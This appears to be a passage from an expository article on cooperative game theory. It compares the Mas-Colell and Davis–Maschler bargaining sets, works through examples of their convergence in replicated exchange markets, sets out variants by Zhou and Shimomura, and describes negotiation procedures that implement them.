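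Suppose instead that a proposal gives every bread owner 1.803 units of each good and every wine owner 2.197 (both rounded). Nobody would do better alone, and no other allocation is better for everybody. But the proposal favours the wine owners and is not competitive.

### Why Mas-Colell dropped the leader

In Davis and Maschler's definition, one player leads an objection and cannot join any reply to it. With a continuum of traders, this rule has no effect, because a coalition can achieve the same outcomes with or without any one of them. Anderson (1994), in *Convergence of the Aumann-Davis-Maschler and Geanakoplos Bargaining Sets*, concludes that in this setting a bargaining set with a single leader is the same as Mas-Colell's. Graziano, Pesce and Urbinati (2023), in *The Equitable Bargaining Set*, describe Mas-Colell's definition as unaffected by "the personal initiative of negligible individuals".

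Mas-Colell proved that his bargaining set in a continuum economy consists of exactly the competitive allocations. He assumed that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, that traders always want more of every good, and that everyone owns some of each good. By Aumann's theorem, the core consists of the same allocations, so allowing replies to objections adds no allocations beyond those in the core.

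### Objections supported by prices

The proof uses objections that arise from a price. Suppose every trader can either accept the proposal or trade at a posted price of 1.4 units of bread per unit of wine. A bread owner would sell 0.8 units of bread for 0.57 units of wine and get a utility of 1.859, compared with 1.803 under the proposal. A wine owner would get 2.197, the same as under the proposal. All the bread owners therefore want to trade, and the wine owners are indifferent. Each wine owner who trades buys 1.6 units of bread, so the trades balance if exactly half of the wine owners join. The traders who join can carry out these trades among themselves, so they have an objection.

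No coalition can reply to it. Members who joined the objection require at least the bundle they bought at the posted price. The others require at least their bundle in the proposal, which they like at least as much as anything they could buy. At the posted price, any bundle that meets these requirements costs at least as much as the trader's endowment is worth, and more if the trader gains. The bundles in a reply would therefore cost more in total than the coalition's endowments are worth, so the coalition could not provide them.

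Mas-Colell also proved the converse, that every justified objection in a continuum has such a price. The remaining step is to show that every noncompetitive allocation faces such an objection. For each price, he adds up the trades that the joining traders want, and a fixed-point theorem gives a price at which the total is zero. The theorem requires the set of possible totals to be convex, which it is in a continuum because any fraction of the indifferent traders can join. The same argument proves that competitive prices exist, because if the proposal gives everybody nothing, everybody joins the objection and its price balances the trades of the whole market.

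The proof depends on the rule that somebody must gain from a reply, because otherwise the objecting coalition could reply to itself by repeating the same trades. Graziano and colleagues recall Mas-Colell's remark that it does not matter whether one member of a replying coalition gains or all do.

This difference matters as much for objections here as it did in the glove game. In the objection above, the wine owners who join gain nothing. If they had to gain, as in Shimomura's version, a wine owner outside the coalition could offer to take the place of one inside for slightly less. Anderson and colleagues prove that with two types of traders and at least two of each type, this version excludes hardly anything. It contains every efficient allocation that treats identical traders alike and leaves nobody worse off than they would be alone. Because such an allocation is efficient, any objection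 to it must leave out some trader. If the coalition contains a trader identical to the one left out, the outsider can take that trader's place and gain. Otherwise all its members are of the other type, and identical traders cannot all gain by trading with each other.

The problem also arises with a continuum of traders. Graziano, Pesce and Urbinati (*Generalized coalitions and bargaining sets*, 2020) report that Mas-Colell suggested solving it by bringing back leaders, but as a small group instead of a single trader.

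### Finite markets and whole numbers

The objection at the price of 1.4 needs exactly half of the wine owners, which would be 1.5 people if there are three traders of each type. The table shows what different coalitions can give each bread owner on average if every wine owner in the coalition gets 2.197, as in the proposal.

| Coalition | Average utility left for a bread owner |
|---|---|
| 2 bread owners, 1 wine owner | 1.859 |
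| 3 bread owners, 2 wine owners | 1.852 |
| 3 bread owners, 1 wine owner | 1.850 |
| 3 bread owners, 3 wine owners | 1.803 |

The coalition in the first row has the ideal ratio, but the third bread owner can reply by taking the place of one of its two bread owners and accepting less. Every objection is open to such a reply unless it includes all three bread owners. Their average utility is then at most 1.852, so two of them can reply by leaving with one wine owner and getting 1.859 each. Every objection therefore has a reply, and the proposal belongs to the Mas-Colell set.

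With four traders of each type, all the bread owners can join two wine owners in an objection that nobody can counter. In general, with n traders of each type, the proposal is outside the set when n is even and inside it when n is odd and at least 3.

Anderson and colleagues show that other proposals behave similarly. Suppose a proposal gives each bread owner α units of each good and each wine owner 4 − α, where α is between √3 and 2. The ideal number of wine owners per bread owner, t, depends on α. A justified objection must include all n bread owners and some number m of wine owners. If a fraction with a smaller denominator is clearly closer to t than m/n is, a smaller coalition with that ratio can reply. Fractions with denominator n are 1/n apart, but for most values of t, some fraction with a denominator of at most n is within about 1/(n√n) of t, which is much closer than m/n usually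 gets.

A proposal is therefore outside the set only if m/n is an exceptionally good approximation. When α is above 2, the same holds with the two types exchanged. The efficient proposals that treat identical traders alike and leave nobody worse off than they would be alone run from α = 1.732 to α = 2.268. Anderson and colleagues prove that the excluded part of this interval has total length at most C/√n, where C is a constant. As the market grows, the Mas-Colell set fills almost the whole interval, while the core shrinks to α = 2. So does Zhou's version of the set, which restricts the replies, because the replies used here meet his conditions.

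However, the replies depend on tiny gains. With 101 traders of each type, the bread owners can object to our proposal by forming a coalition with 50 wine owners, and two bread owners who reply with one wine owner gain less than 0.00001 each. If traders joined a reply only when they gained at least 0.0001, the objection would stand. Convergence fails here because any gain counts, however small, and small costs of forming a new coalition could restore it in this case.

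Hervés-Estévez and Moreno-García (2015), in *On bargaining sets for finite economies*, offer a shorter but flawed proof. They use a proposal for which t is the irrational number 1/√2, and conclude that the proposal faces no justified objection in any finite market because no two whole numbers have this ratio. But a finite market also limits the replies. With seven traders of each type, seven bread owners and five wine owners have a justified objection, because no fraction with a denominator up to 7 is closer to 1/√2 than 5/7. The theorem of Anderson and colleagues does not depend on this argument.

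### What a leader contributes

With three traders of each type, the Davis–Maschler definition excludes the same proposal. One bread owner can lead an objection against one wine owner, joined by the other two bread owners and the other two wine owners. If the leader keeps only 1.803, the other two bread owners can get 1.876 each. No coalition without the leader can give them more than 1.859. The objection can also give the leader and the two wine owners who join it the small gains that the definition requires.

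The leader accepts about 0.057 less than the 1.859 that the ideal ratio would provide. Having two wine owners instead of one and a half reduces the bread owners' total by only 0.023, so the leader's sacrifice more than covers the loss. In larger markets with an odd n, this loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, while the amount the leader can give up stays the same. Shapley and Shubik proved in 1984 that the Davis–Maschler set approaches the competitive allocations when one replicates a TU market with smooth preferences. The bread and wine market meets their conditions, so as it grows, the Davis–Maschler set closes in on α = 2, while the Mas-Colell set spreads over nearly the whole interval.

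Anderson extended the convergence result to markets without transferable utility and to sequences of markets that are not replicas. His theorem for a single leader assumes that:

- no trader's endowment exceeds a common bound;
- preferences are smooth, which also implies that traders with positive income want some of every good;
- nearly all traders have preferences and endowments from a limited (compact) family.

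He measures a proposal's distance from a competitive allocation by how much income traders could give up, at suitable prices, and still afford something as good as their proposed bundle. The average amount goes to 0 as the number of traders grows, but the theorem gives no rate. Anderson's version bars the leader from replies but does not require a named target to take part in them. This allows more replies than the original definition, so the resulting set contains the original one and convergence holds for both.

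John Geanakoplos introduced a version of the bargaining set with a group of leaders in 1978. The leaders can be a small fraction of all traders, and none of them can join a reply. Geanakoplos proved convergence for TU markets with smooth preferences, and Anderson dropped both conditions. If endowments have a common bound and enough traders are willing to substitute any good for any other at bounded rates, the average income gap is at most a constant divided by the number of leaders. The number of leaders can grow almost as fast as the number of traders N, even while the leaders' share of the market falls to 0, so the gap can shrink almost as fast as 1/N.

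Anderson's proof follows Mas-Colell's search for a price. In a finite market, an indifferent trader has to join the coalition or stay out, so the trades may not balance. By the Shapley–Folkman theorem, the imbalance depends on the number of goods and the size of the largest endowments, and it does not grow with the number of traders. The leaders accept a bundle that is only as good as the one in the proposal, and what they forgo covers the imbalance. Without leaders, even a small imbalance can make the objection fail. If preferences are smooth, the coalition can spread the imbalance over many members with a total loss that falls towards 0, so one leader is enough.

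Everyone would therefore rather let somebody else lead an objection, because leaders give up nearly all of their gain and commit themselves not to join a reply, even one that would benefit them. Anderson considers an objection with one leader more likely to form than one with many, and suggests that the Geanakoplos set may be too small to predict how people bargain. He also sees no way to represent the importance of a single leader in a continuum model.

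### Changing who may join, and on what terms

Another way to avoid the whole-number problem is to let traders join a coalition with part of their endowment, an idea Jean-Pierre Aubin introduced in 1979. With one trader of each type, the bread owner can then join with everything and the wine owner with half, which gives the ideal ratio. Hervés-Estévez and Moreno-García prove in *A bargaining-Walras approach for finite economies* (2016) that when traders can take part this way in both objections and replies, the bargaining set of a finite economy with convex preferences equals its competitive allocations. Partial participation makes replies easier as well as objections, so the result is not obvious. A reply must give anyone who took part in the objection more than the objection did, however small their part was.

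Graziano and colleagues extend this theorem to markets where a few large traders, such as monopolists or cartels, deal with a continuum of small ones. Benyamin Shitovitz showed in 1989 that Mas-Colell's original set can be larger than the core in these markets, even when the core contains only competitive allocations. With partial participation, the equivalence holds again if the large traders have convex preferences. Only large traders who are indifferent need to join an objection with just part of their endowment.

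A trader whose endowment is a house cannot commit half of it. *Stable allocations in discrete exchange economies* (2022) adapts the bargaining set to indivisible goods and proves that it is non-empty by giving an algorithm that finds a member. Earlier existence proofs often rely on fixed-point theorems instead.

In their 2015 paper, Hervés-Estévez and Moreno-García also define a bargaining set for replicated markets in which coalitions again consist of whole traders. If a bread owner takes part in an objection, every bread owner, including those left out, will join a reply only if it gives them more than the objection gave a bread owner. This stops the third bread owner from underbidding the other two. Two bread owners and one wine owner can therefore object to our proposal in any market with at least two traders of each type, and nobody can reply, even in a larger copy of the market.

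This set usually, but not always, converges to the competitive allocations. Hervés-Estévez and Moreno-García give an example with two types of traders in which preferences have a kink, so that a range of prices balances the market at one ratio of the types. For some proposals, only this ratio supports a justified objection, but the ratio is irrational, so no coalition in a finite market can have it. They restore exact convergence by adding leaders, but their leader is a whole type of traders instead of one person. Any type whose members all join an objection can lead it, and the objection stands if nobody can reply without that type.

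The equitable bargaining set of Graziano and colleagues also limits competition between identical traders. Traders join an objection or a reply only if their bundle is at least as good as that of every other trader of their type. In the bread and wine market, this again prevents the third bread owner from undercutting the other two, so the set excludes our proposal whenever n is at least 2. The paper's general convergence theorem covers a different case, in which one type owns the entire supply of a good that everyone needs. The equitable set of a sufficiently replicated market then lies inside the core and so shrinks to the competitive allocations.

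The equitable rule also makes small objections effective. In a continuum, allowing only coalitions below a certain size to object leaves the core unchanged, but Schjødt and Sloth showed in 1994 that it can enlarge the Mas-Colell set. For example, the justified objection to our proposal includes all the bread owners and half of the wine owners, which is three quarters of the market. If a smaller coalition with the same ratio objects, the bread owners outside it can underbid those inside. The equitable rule forbids this, and Graziano and colleagues prove that if a continuum has only countably many types of traders, arbitrarily small coalitions are enough to exclude every non-competitive allocation.

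## Reasons for choosing the coalition form, and reasons against it

In a market with a continuum of traders, it makes no difference who leads an objection, so it is natural to let coalitions object. In a game with finitely many players, the coalition form needs other reasons, and the literature gives two. The coalition form uses the same objections that define the core, and nobody has to name a leader or a target.

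### The same act as in the core

The core excludes a proposal if some coalition can leave and do better. *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games* adopts Mas-Colell's form of the bargaining set because it starts from the same kind of objection and only adds a rule for answering it.

But Davis and Maschler's objections are almost the same as objections by a coalition. If a coalition S can leave with a gain for every member, then any member i also has an objection against any player j outside S. Iñarra and colleagues accordingly define the core both ways, as the proposals to which no coalition objects and as those at which no player objects against another. The two forms differ mainly in who may reply to an objection, and the resemblance to the core does not determine who should be allowed to.

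The exception is the grand coalition, which can never object in the player form because nobody is outside it. This is harmless in a TU game, where every proposal distributes all of v(N). If proposals can waste something, as in the voting games, the coalition form lets all the players object together, while the player form needs a separate condition to exclude waste.

### No leader and no target

Removing the leader has the clear advantage that the coalition and the division alone determine whether an objection is justified, and one linear program can test a proposal.

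In an actual negotiation, though, somebody has to speak first. Under the negotiation rules described below for Mas-Colell's set, one player proposes the objecting coalition and another rejects it. The proposer has no special status after that and may join the reply.

In the player form, an objection challenges one player's share, and that player must show that they can keep it. In the coalition form, an objection has no target and fails if any coalition can disrupt it, for whatever reason. Most criticism of the coalition form concerns counterobjections that disrupt an objection without giving anyone a good reason to keep the original proposal.

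### Which replies should count

The five-player game from the opening section shows how much the choice of the coalition form matters. All five players together earn 5. Players 1 and 2 can earn 2.1 as a pair, and so can any two of players 3, 4 and 5. Players 1 and 2 can also join one of those other pairs to earn 4.2. The proposal gives each player 1.

The table lists some replies to two objections. In the first, players 1 and 2 leave with 1.05 each. In the second, players 1, 2, 3 and 4 leave with 1.04, 1.04, 1.06 and 1.06. Mas-Colell's definition allows all the listed replies, and the table shows which ones still count under three stricter rules.

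| Objection by | Reply by | Relation between the coalitions | Strong set | Zhou's set | Steady set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 3, 4 | no member in common | yes | no | no |
| 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | the reply includes all objectors | yes | no | no |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2 | the reply comes from inside | no | no | no |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 5 | partial overlap | yes | yes | no |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | partial overlap | yes | yes | yes |

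The reply by players 3 and 4 to players 1 and 2 is the hardest to defend. Both pairs can leave at the same time, and the fact that both want to is hardly a reason to keep the proposal.

Lin Zhou's 1994 definition requires a partial overlap between the objecting and replying coalitions. No reply to players 1 and 2 has one, so the equal split is outside Zhou's set. The set does include a proposal that gives players 1 and 2 the full 1.05 each and the others about 0.967 each. Players 3, 4 and 5 then compete for partners as in the majority game, while players 1 and 2 have no reason to leave as a pair.

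Zhou's rule also guarantees that nobody gets less than they could earn alone. A replying coalition must include at least one objector and leave out at least one other, so nobody can reply to an objection made by a single player. This excludes proposals in which one player pays another a hundred units for nothing.

A drawback of the rule is that Zhou's set can exclude the points that prove the older bargaining sets non-empty. In this game it excludes the equal split, which is the nucleolus and belongs to the kernel. Iñarra and colleagues conclude that Zhou's set and the steady set are "not quite in the same family" as the other two. Zhou proved by other means that every TU game has at least one coalition structure with an efficient division in his set.

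In NTU games, Zhou's set can be empty whatever coalitions form. In Shimomura's example with four researchers, any three can choose between a plan that pays them up to 6, 4 and 1 and another that pays up to 3, 5 and 2, with the roles rotating from one trio to the next. All four together get 1.5 each, and smaller groups get at most 0.5 each. The proposals in Shimomura's variant of the Mas-Colell set pay nobody more than 1, so all four researchers can object by working together. No coalition partially overlaps the grand coalition, so nobody can counter this objection under Zhou's rule.

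Shimomura also studies two weaker restrictions on replies. In the natural bargaining set, a replying coalition only has to include at least one objector. In the precise bargaining set, it must also leave out at least one. In the five-player game, the equal split is in the natural set but not the precise set. It is in the natural set because players 1, 2, 3 and 4 can reply to players 1 and 2. In every NTU game, even the precise set is non-empty for some coalition structure, although it may contain only inefficient proposals.

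The strong bargaining set in *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games* rules out replies from inside the objecting coalition. This brings it closer to Davis and Maschler's definition, in which every reply includes the target, who is outside that coalition. But a reply from inside is often more credible than one from a separate group. If players 1 and 2 have been offered 1.04 each and can get 1.05 each by dropping players 3 and 4, they have a reason to abandon the objection. An earlier section also showed that, in convex games, the bargaining set equals the core even without this restriction.

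Shimomura's steady set addresses the problem that a coalition able to answer one objection may be unable to answer another by the same players. Players 3 and 5 can answer the four-player objection in the table only because it offers player 3 no more than 1.06. The same four players could instead take 1.02, 1.02, 1.12 and 1.04. Player 3 would then need 1.12 and player 5 at least 1, but together they earn only 2.1. Shimomura argues that a coalition will hesitate to reply in such cases, so a reply counts in the steady set only if the replying coalition could answer every objection by the same objectors.

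Players 1, 2, 3 and 5 meet this standard. They can gain 0.2 in total, as much as the objectors can, and they do not have to pay player 4, who always receives some of the objectors' gain. Another version, the strong steady set, requires everyone who joins a reply to gain, but in TU games this leaves the set unchanged.

### Replies to replies

A reply may also fail to last. Suppose players 1 and 2 object with 1.05 each and players 3 and 4 reply with 1.05 each. Players 3 and 5 can then pair up on the same terms, which gives player 5 more than the original 1 and leaves player 3 no worse off. If all players hold out for the latest offer they have received, the exchange ends there, because everyone has now been offered 1.05 and no coalition can give its members more. The reply by players 3 and 4 has failed, but it still counts under Mas-Colell's definition.

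The consistent bargaining set of Dutta, Ray, Sengupta and Vohra counts a reply only if it survives further replies. According to the survey by Iñarra and colleagues, this set equals the Mas-Colell set in superadditive games with three players. It is empty in some games with four players, and it can contain proposals that give a player less than that player could earn alone. Iñarra and colleagues also write that nobody knows whether it always contains the nucleolus, or whether it always shares a point with the kernel when the core is empty.

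The player form has some of the same problems. In the five-player game, player 1 can object to player 3 by joining player 2, and player 3 may answer by joining player 4, who is not part of the objection. In his 1991 textbook, Roger Myerson requires the objecting and replying coalitions to share a member in the player form too. Iñarra and colleagues use this game to show that his version can also exclude the nucleolus.

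### What the player form keeps

A reply by a separate group makes more sense when the objection is against a particular player. Player 1's objection implies that player 3 gets too much. Player 3 answers this claim by joining player 4, which shows that player 3 can keep their share without player 1's cooperation, although players 1 and 2 can still leave. In the coalition form, nobody has made a claim against player 3, so the same reply doesn't serve this purpose.

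The player form is also consistent across smaller disputes. Suppose some players accept their proposed payoffs and the others reconsider how to divide the rest. In this smaller problem, called a reduced game, any group of the others except the full group can still recruit players who have accepted, at the payoffs they accepted. Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze proved in 1974 that if a proposal has no justified objections in the player form, it has none in any of its reduced games either, provided the definition allows all preimputations.

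Mas-Colell's set does not have this property. In the earlier five-player game, players 1, 2 and 3 play the majority game while players 4 and 5 earn 1 as a pair. If players 1, 2 and 3 accept 1/3 each, player 4 could recruit two of them, give them 2/3 of the 1 they earn together, and keep 1/3. Player 5 could do the same. In the reduced game, players 4 and 5 divide 1 and each could get 1/3 without the other, so both definitions require each to get at least 1/3. In the full game, the Davis–Maschler set still requires this, but the Mas-Colell set allows any division between the two.

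Iñarra and colleagues present a theorem that the Davis–Maschler set, defined over all preimputations, is the only solution that satisfies consistency, converse consistency, non-emptiness and a rule for two-player games. The theorem is wrong, because converse consistency is the false pairwise test from the section on Davis and Maschler. The only solution that satisfies these conditions is a larger set, which includes every imputation of the majority game.

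Another advantage of the Davis–Maschler set is that, for any TU game, it equals the core once the grand coalition's worth v(N) is large enough, with the other worths held fixed. According to the same survey, Josep Izquierdo and Carles Rafels proved this in 2012, and the Mas-Colell set and the Shimomura version have no such threshold in general.

The Mas-Colell set can contain very unequal proposals that the Davis–Maschler set excludes. In the earlier four-player example, any two of players 1, 2 and 3 can earn 1. Suppose that all four players together earn W instead of 3/2, and that player 4 takes all of it. The first three players can still counter each other's objections, so the proposal stays in the Mas-Colell set even if W is a million. The Davis–Maschler set excludes it once W is at least 3/2, because the core is then non-empty, and in four-player games with a non-empty core the Davis–Maschler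 set equals the core.

A definition can also let groups object while still requiring each objection to be directed against a particular target. In *Generalized Nucleolus, Kernels, and Bargaining Sets for Cooperative Games with Restricted Cooperation*, Naumova allows objections and counterobjections between the members of a chosen family of coalitions. If the family contains only single players, each objection is by one player against another, as in Davis and Maschler's definition. With larger coalitions in the family, one group can object to another.

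### Deriving the sets from rules of negotiation

Neither definition describes a procedure that players could follow. In *Implementing the Mas-Colell Bargaining Set*, Serrano and Vohra recall Mas-Colell's remark that the concept will not have earned its name until someone derives it from a process of bargaining. Finding such a derivation is part of the Nash program, which John Nash began in 1953. In *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program*, Serrano (2020) describes the program's aim as finding rules of negotiation under which self-interested players arrive at a given cooperative solution.

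An objection and the reply to it often need the same player, so they cannot both be carried out. In 1999, Ezra Einy and David Wettstein proposed rules that could prescribe impossible outcomes if players departed from equilibrium. A year later, David Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein avoided this by adding outside players. Roberto Serrano and Rajiv Vohra found rules that avoid impossible outcomes without outside players. They had already proved that no set of rules produces exactly the bargaining set as its Nash equilibrium outcomes, so they used subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every player's strategy must be a best response at each point of the negotiation.

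Their rules apply to exchange economies in which a planner knows what everyone owns but not what they prefer:

1. All players announce an allocation for the whole economy and an order in which to speak. The rules combine the announced orders into one, in such a way that any player can move to first place by changing their own announcement. If the allocations differ, everyone keeps their endowment, except that the last player in the order loses part of theirs. If the allocations agree, the common one becomes the status quo x.
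2. The first player proposes a coalition S and a division y of what its members own. The others respond in turn. Members of S can accept, reject or return to x, while outsiders can only accept or reject. If everybody accepts, the first player decides one period later whether to carry out y or return to x. If S is the grand coalition, the others can only accept or return to x, and returning takes effect immediately.
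3. The first player to reject must propose another coalition T with a division z. T has to include the rejector and somebody else, and it must leave out at least one member of S. If anyone in T refuses, the rejector gets nothing. The others then get the outcome under y if the first to refuse belongs to S, and under x if not. If everyone in T accepts, the rejector decides after another period whether to carry out z or return to x.

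The third step reproduces Mas-Colell's counterobjection. A member of T who refuses z gets what y offers if they belong to S and what x offers otherwise, so the rejector has to offer each member at least that amount. Requiring T to leave out a member of S does not change the bargaining set. Einy and Wettstein showed that if an objection to a proposal in the set has a counterobjection, it also has one that meets this condition.

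Suppose the players agree on a status quo with a justified objection. A player who would gain from the objection can move to first place and propose it. Anyone who rejects it will find no willing partners and end up with nothing, so everybody accepts, and the status quo cannot be an equilibrium outcome.

Suppose that the status quo belongs to the set. If the first player proposes an objection, somebody can reject it and make a successful counterproposal. If the counterproposal excludes the first player, that player gets no more than under x. If it includes the first player, it must exclude another member of S, who would rather return to x before that happens. The first player therefore gains nothing by objecting. In equilibrium, nobody objects, and all players announce the same allocation. The first player proposes it to everybody, and the next player returns to the status quo, which takes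 effect at once.

The rules also need a small penalty for delay, because Mas-Colell's definition requires a counterobjection to make somebody better off. The penalty makes players refuse a counterproposal that only matches what they already have, which they might otherwise accept and so defeat a justified objection. As the penalty goes to 0, the equilibrium outcomes approach the efficient and individually rational part of the Mas-Colell set, together with limit points that may lie outside it. Serrano and Vohra explain that these limit points cannot be excluded, because the set is not always closed.

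They had earlier designed similar rules for the Davis–Maschler set, where a reply only has to match the objection and this problem does not arise. Since both forms have a foundation in negotiation, having one is not a reason to prefer the coalition form. The rules for the Mas-Colell set do not narrow it either, since every allocation in it is an equilibrium outcome when the cost of delay is small enough.

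It is also doubtful that such rules, which involve matching announcements and can leave a rejector with nothing, closely resemble real bargaining. Serrano mentions Vicente Salas-Fumás's criticism that this kind of work gives too little attention to transaction costs. Serrano and Vohra left the problem open for the consistent set because its chain of replies has no fixed length. *A noncooperative approach to the Mas-Colell bargaining set* (2011) later returned to the coalition form.

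### Which form recent work uses

Most game theorists probably do not prefer the coalition form, judging by recent surveys. The survey by Iñarra and colleagues, published in *Revue économique* in 2020, starts from the player form. It proves the main properties of the Davis–Maschler set first, then introduces the sets of Mas-Colell, Zhou and Shimomura under the heading "Modified Versions". Grabisch and Lorenzini describe both forms as among the most widely used, but their formal definition is the player form, which requires that no agent has a justified objection against another.

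Recent applications use both forms. In 2026, the study on assigning credit to the features of a prediction model used the player form, while the work on contracts under uncertainty used the coalition form. Iñarra and colleagues cite two papers from 2018 and 2019 on games in which players can partially join a coalition, one using each form.

The theory of large markets usually starts from the coalition form. The recent work on partial participation and on equal treatment of identical traders builds on Mas-Colell's definition, even though his set can fail to converge in finite markets. These examples suggest that the choice of form depends on the field. They do not support a general preference for the coalition form, and they are too few to show how common each form is overall.
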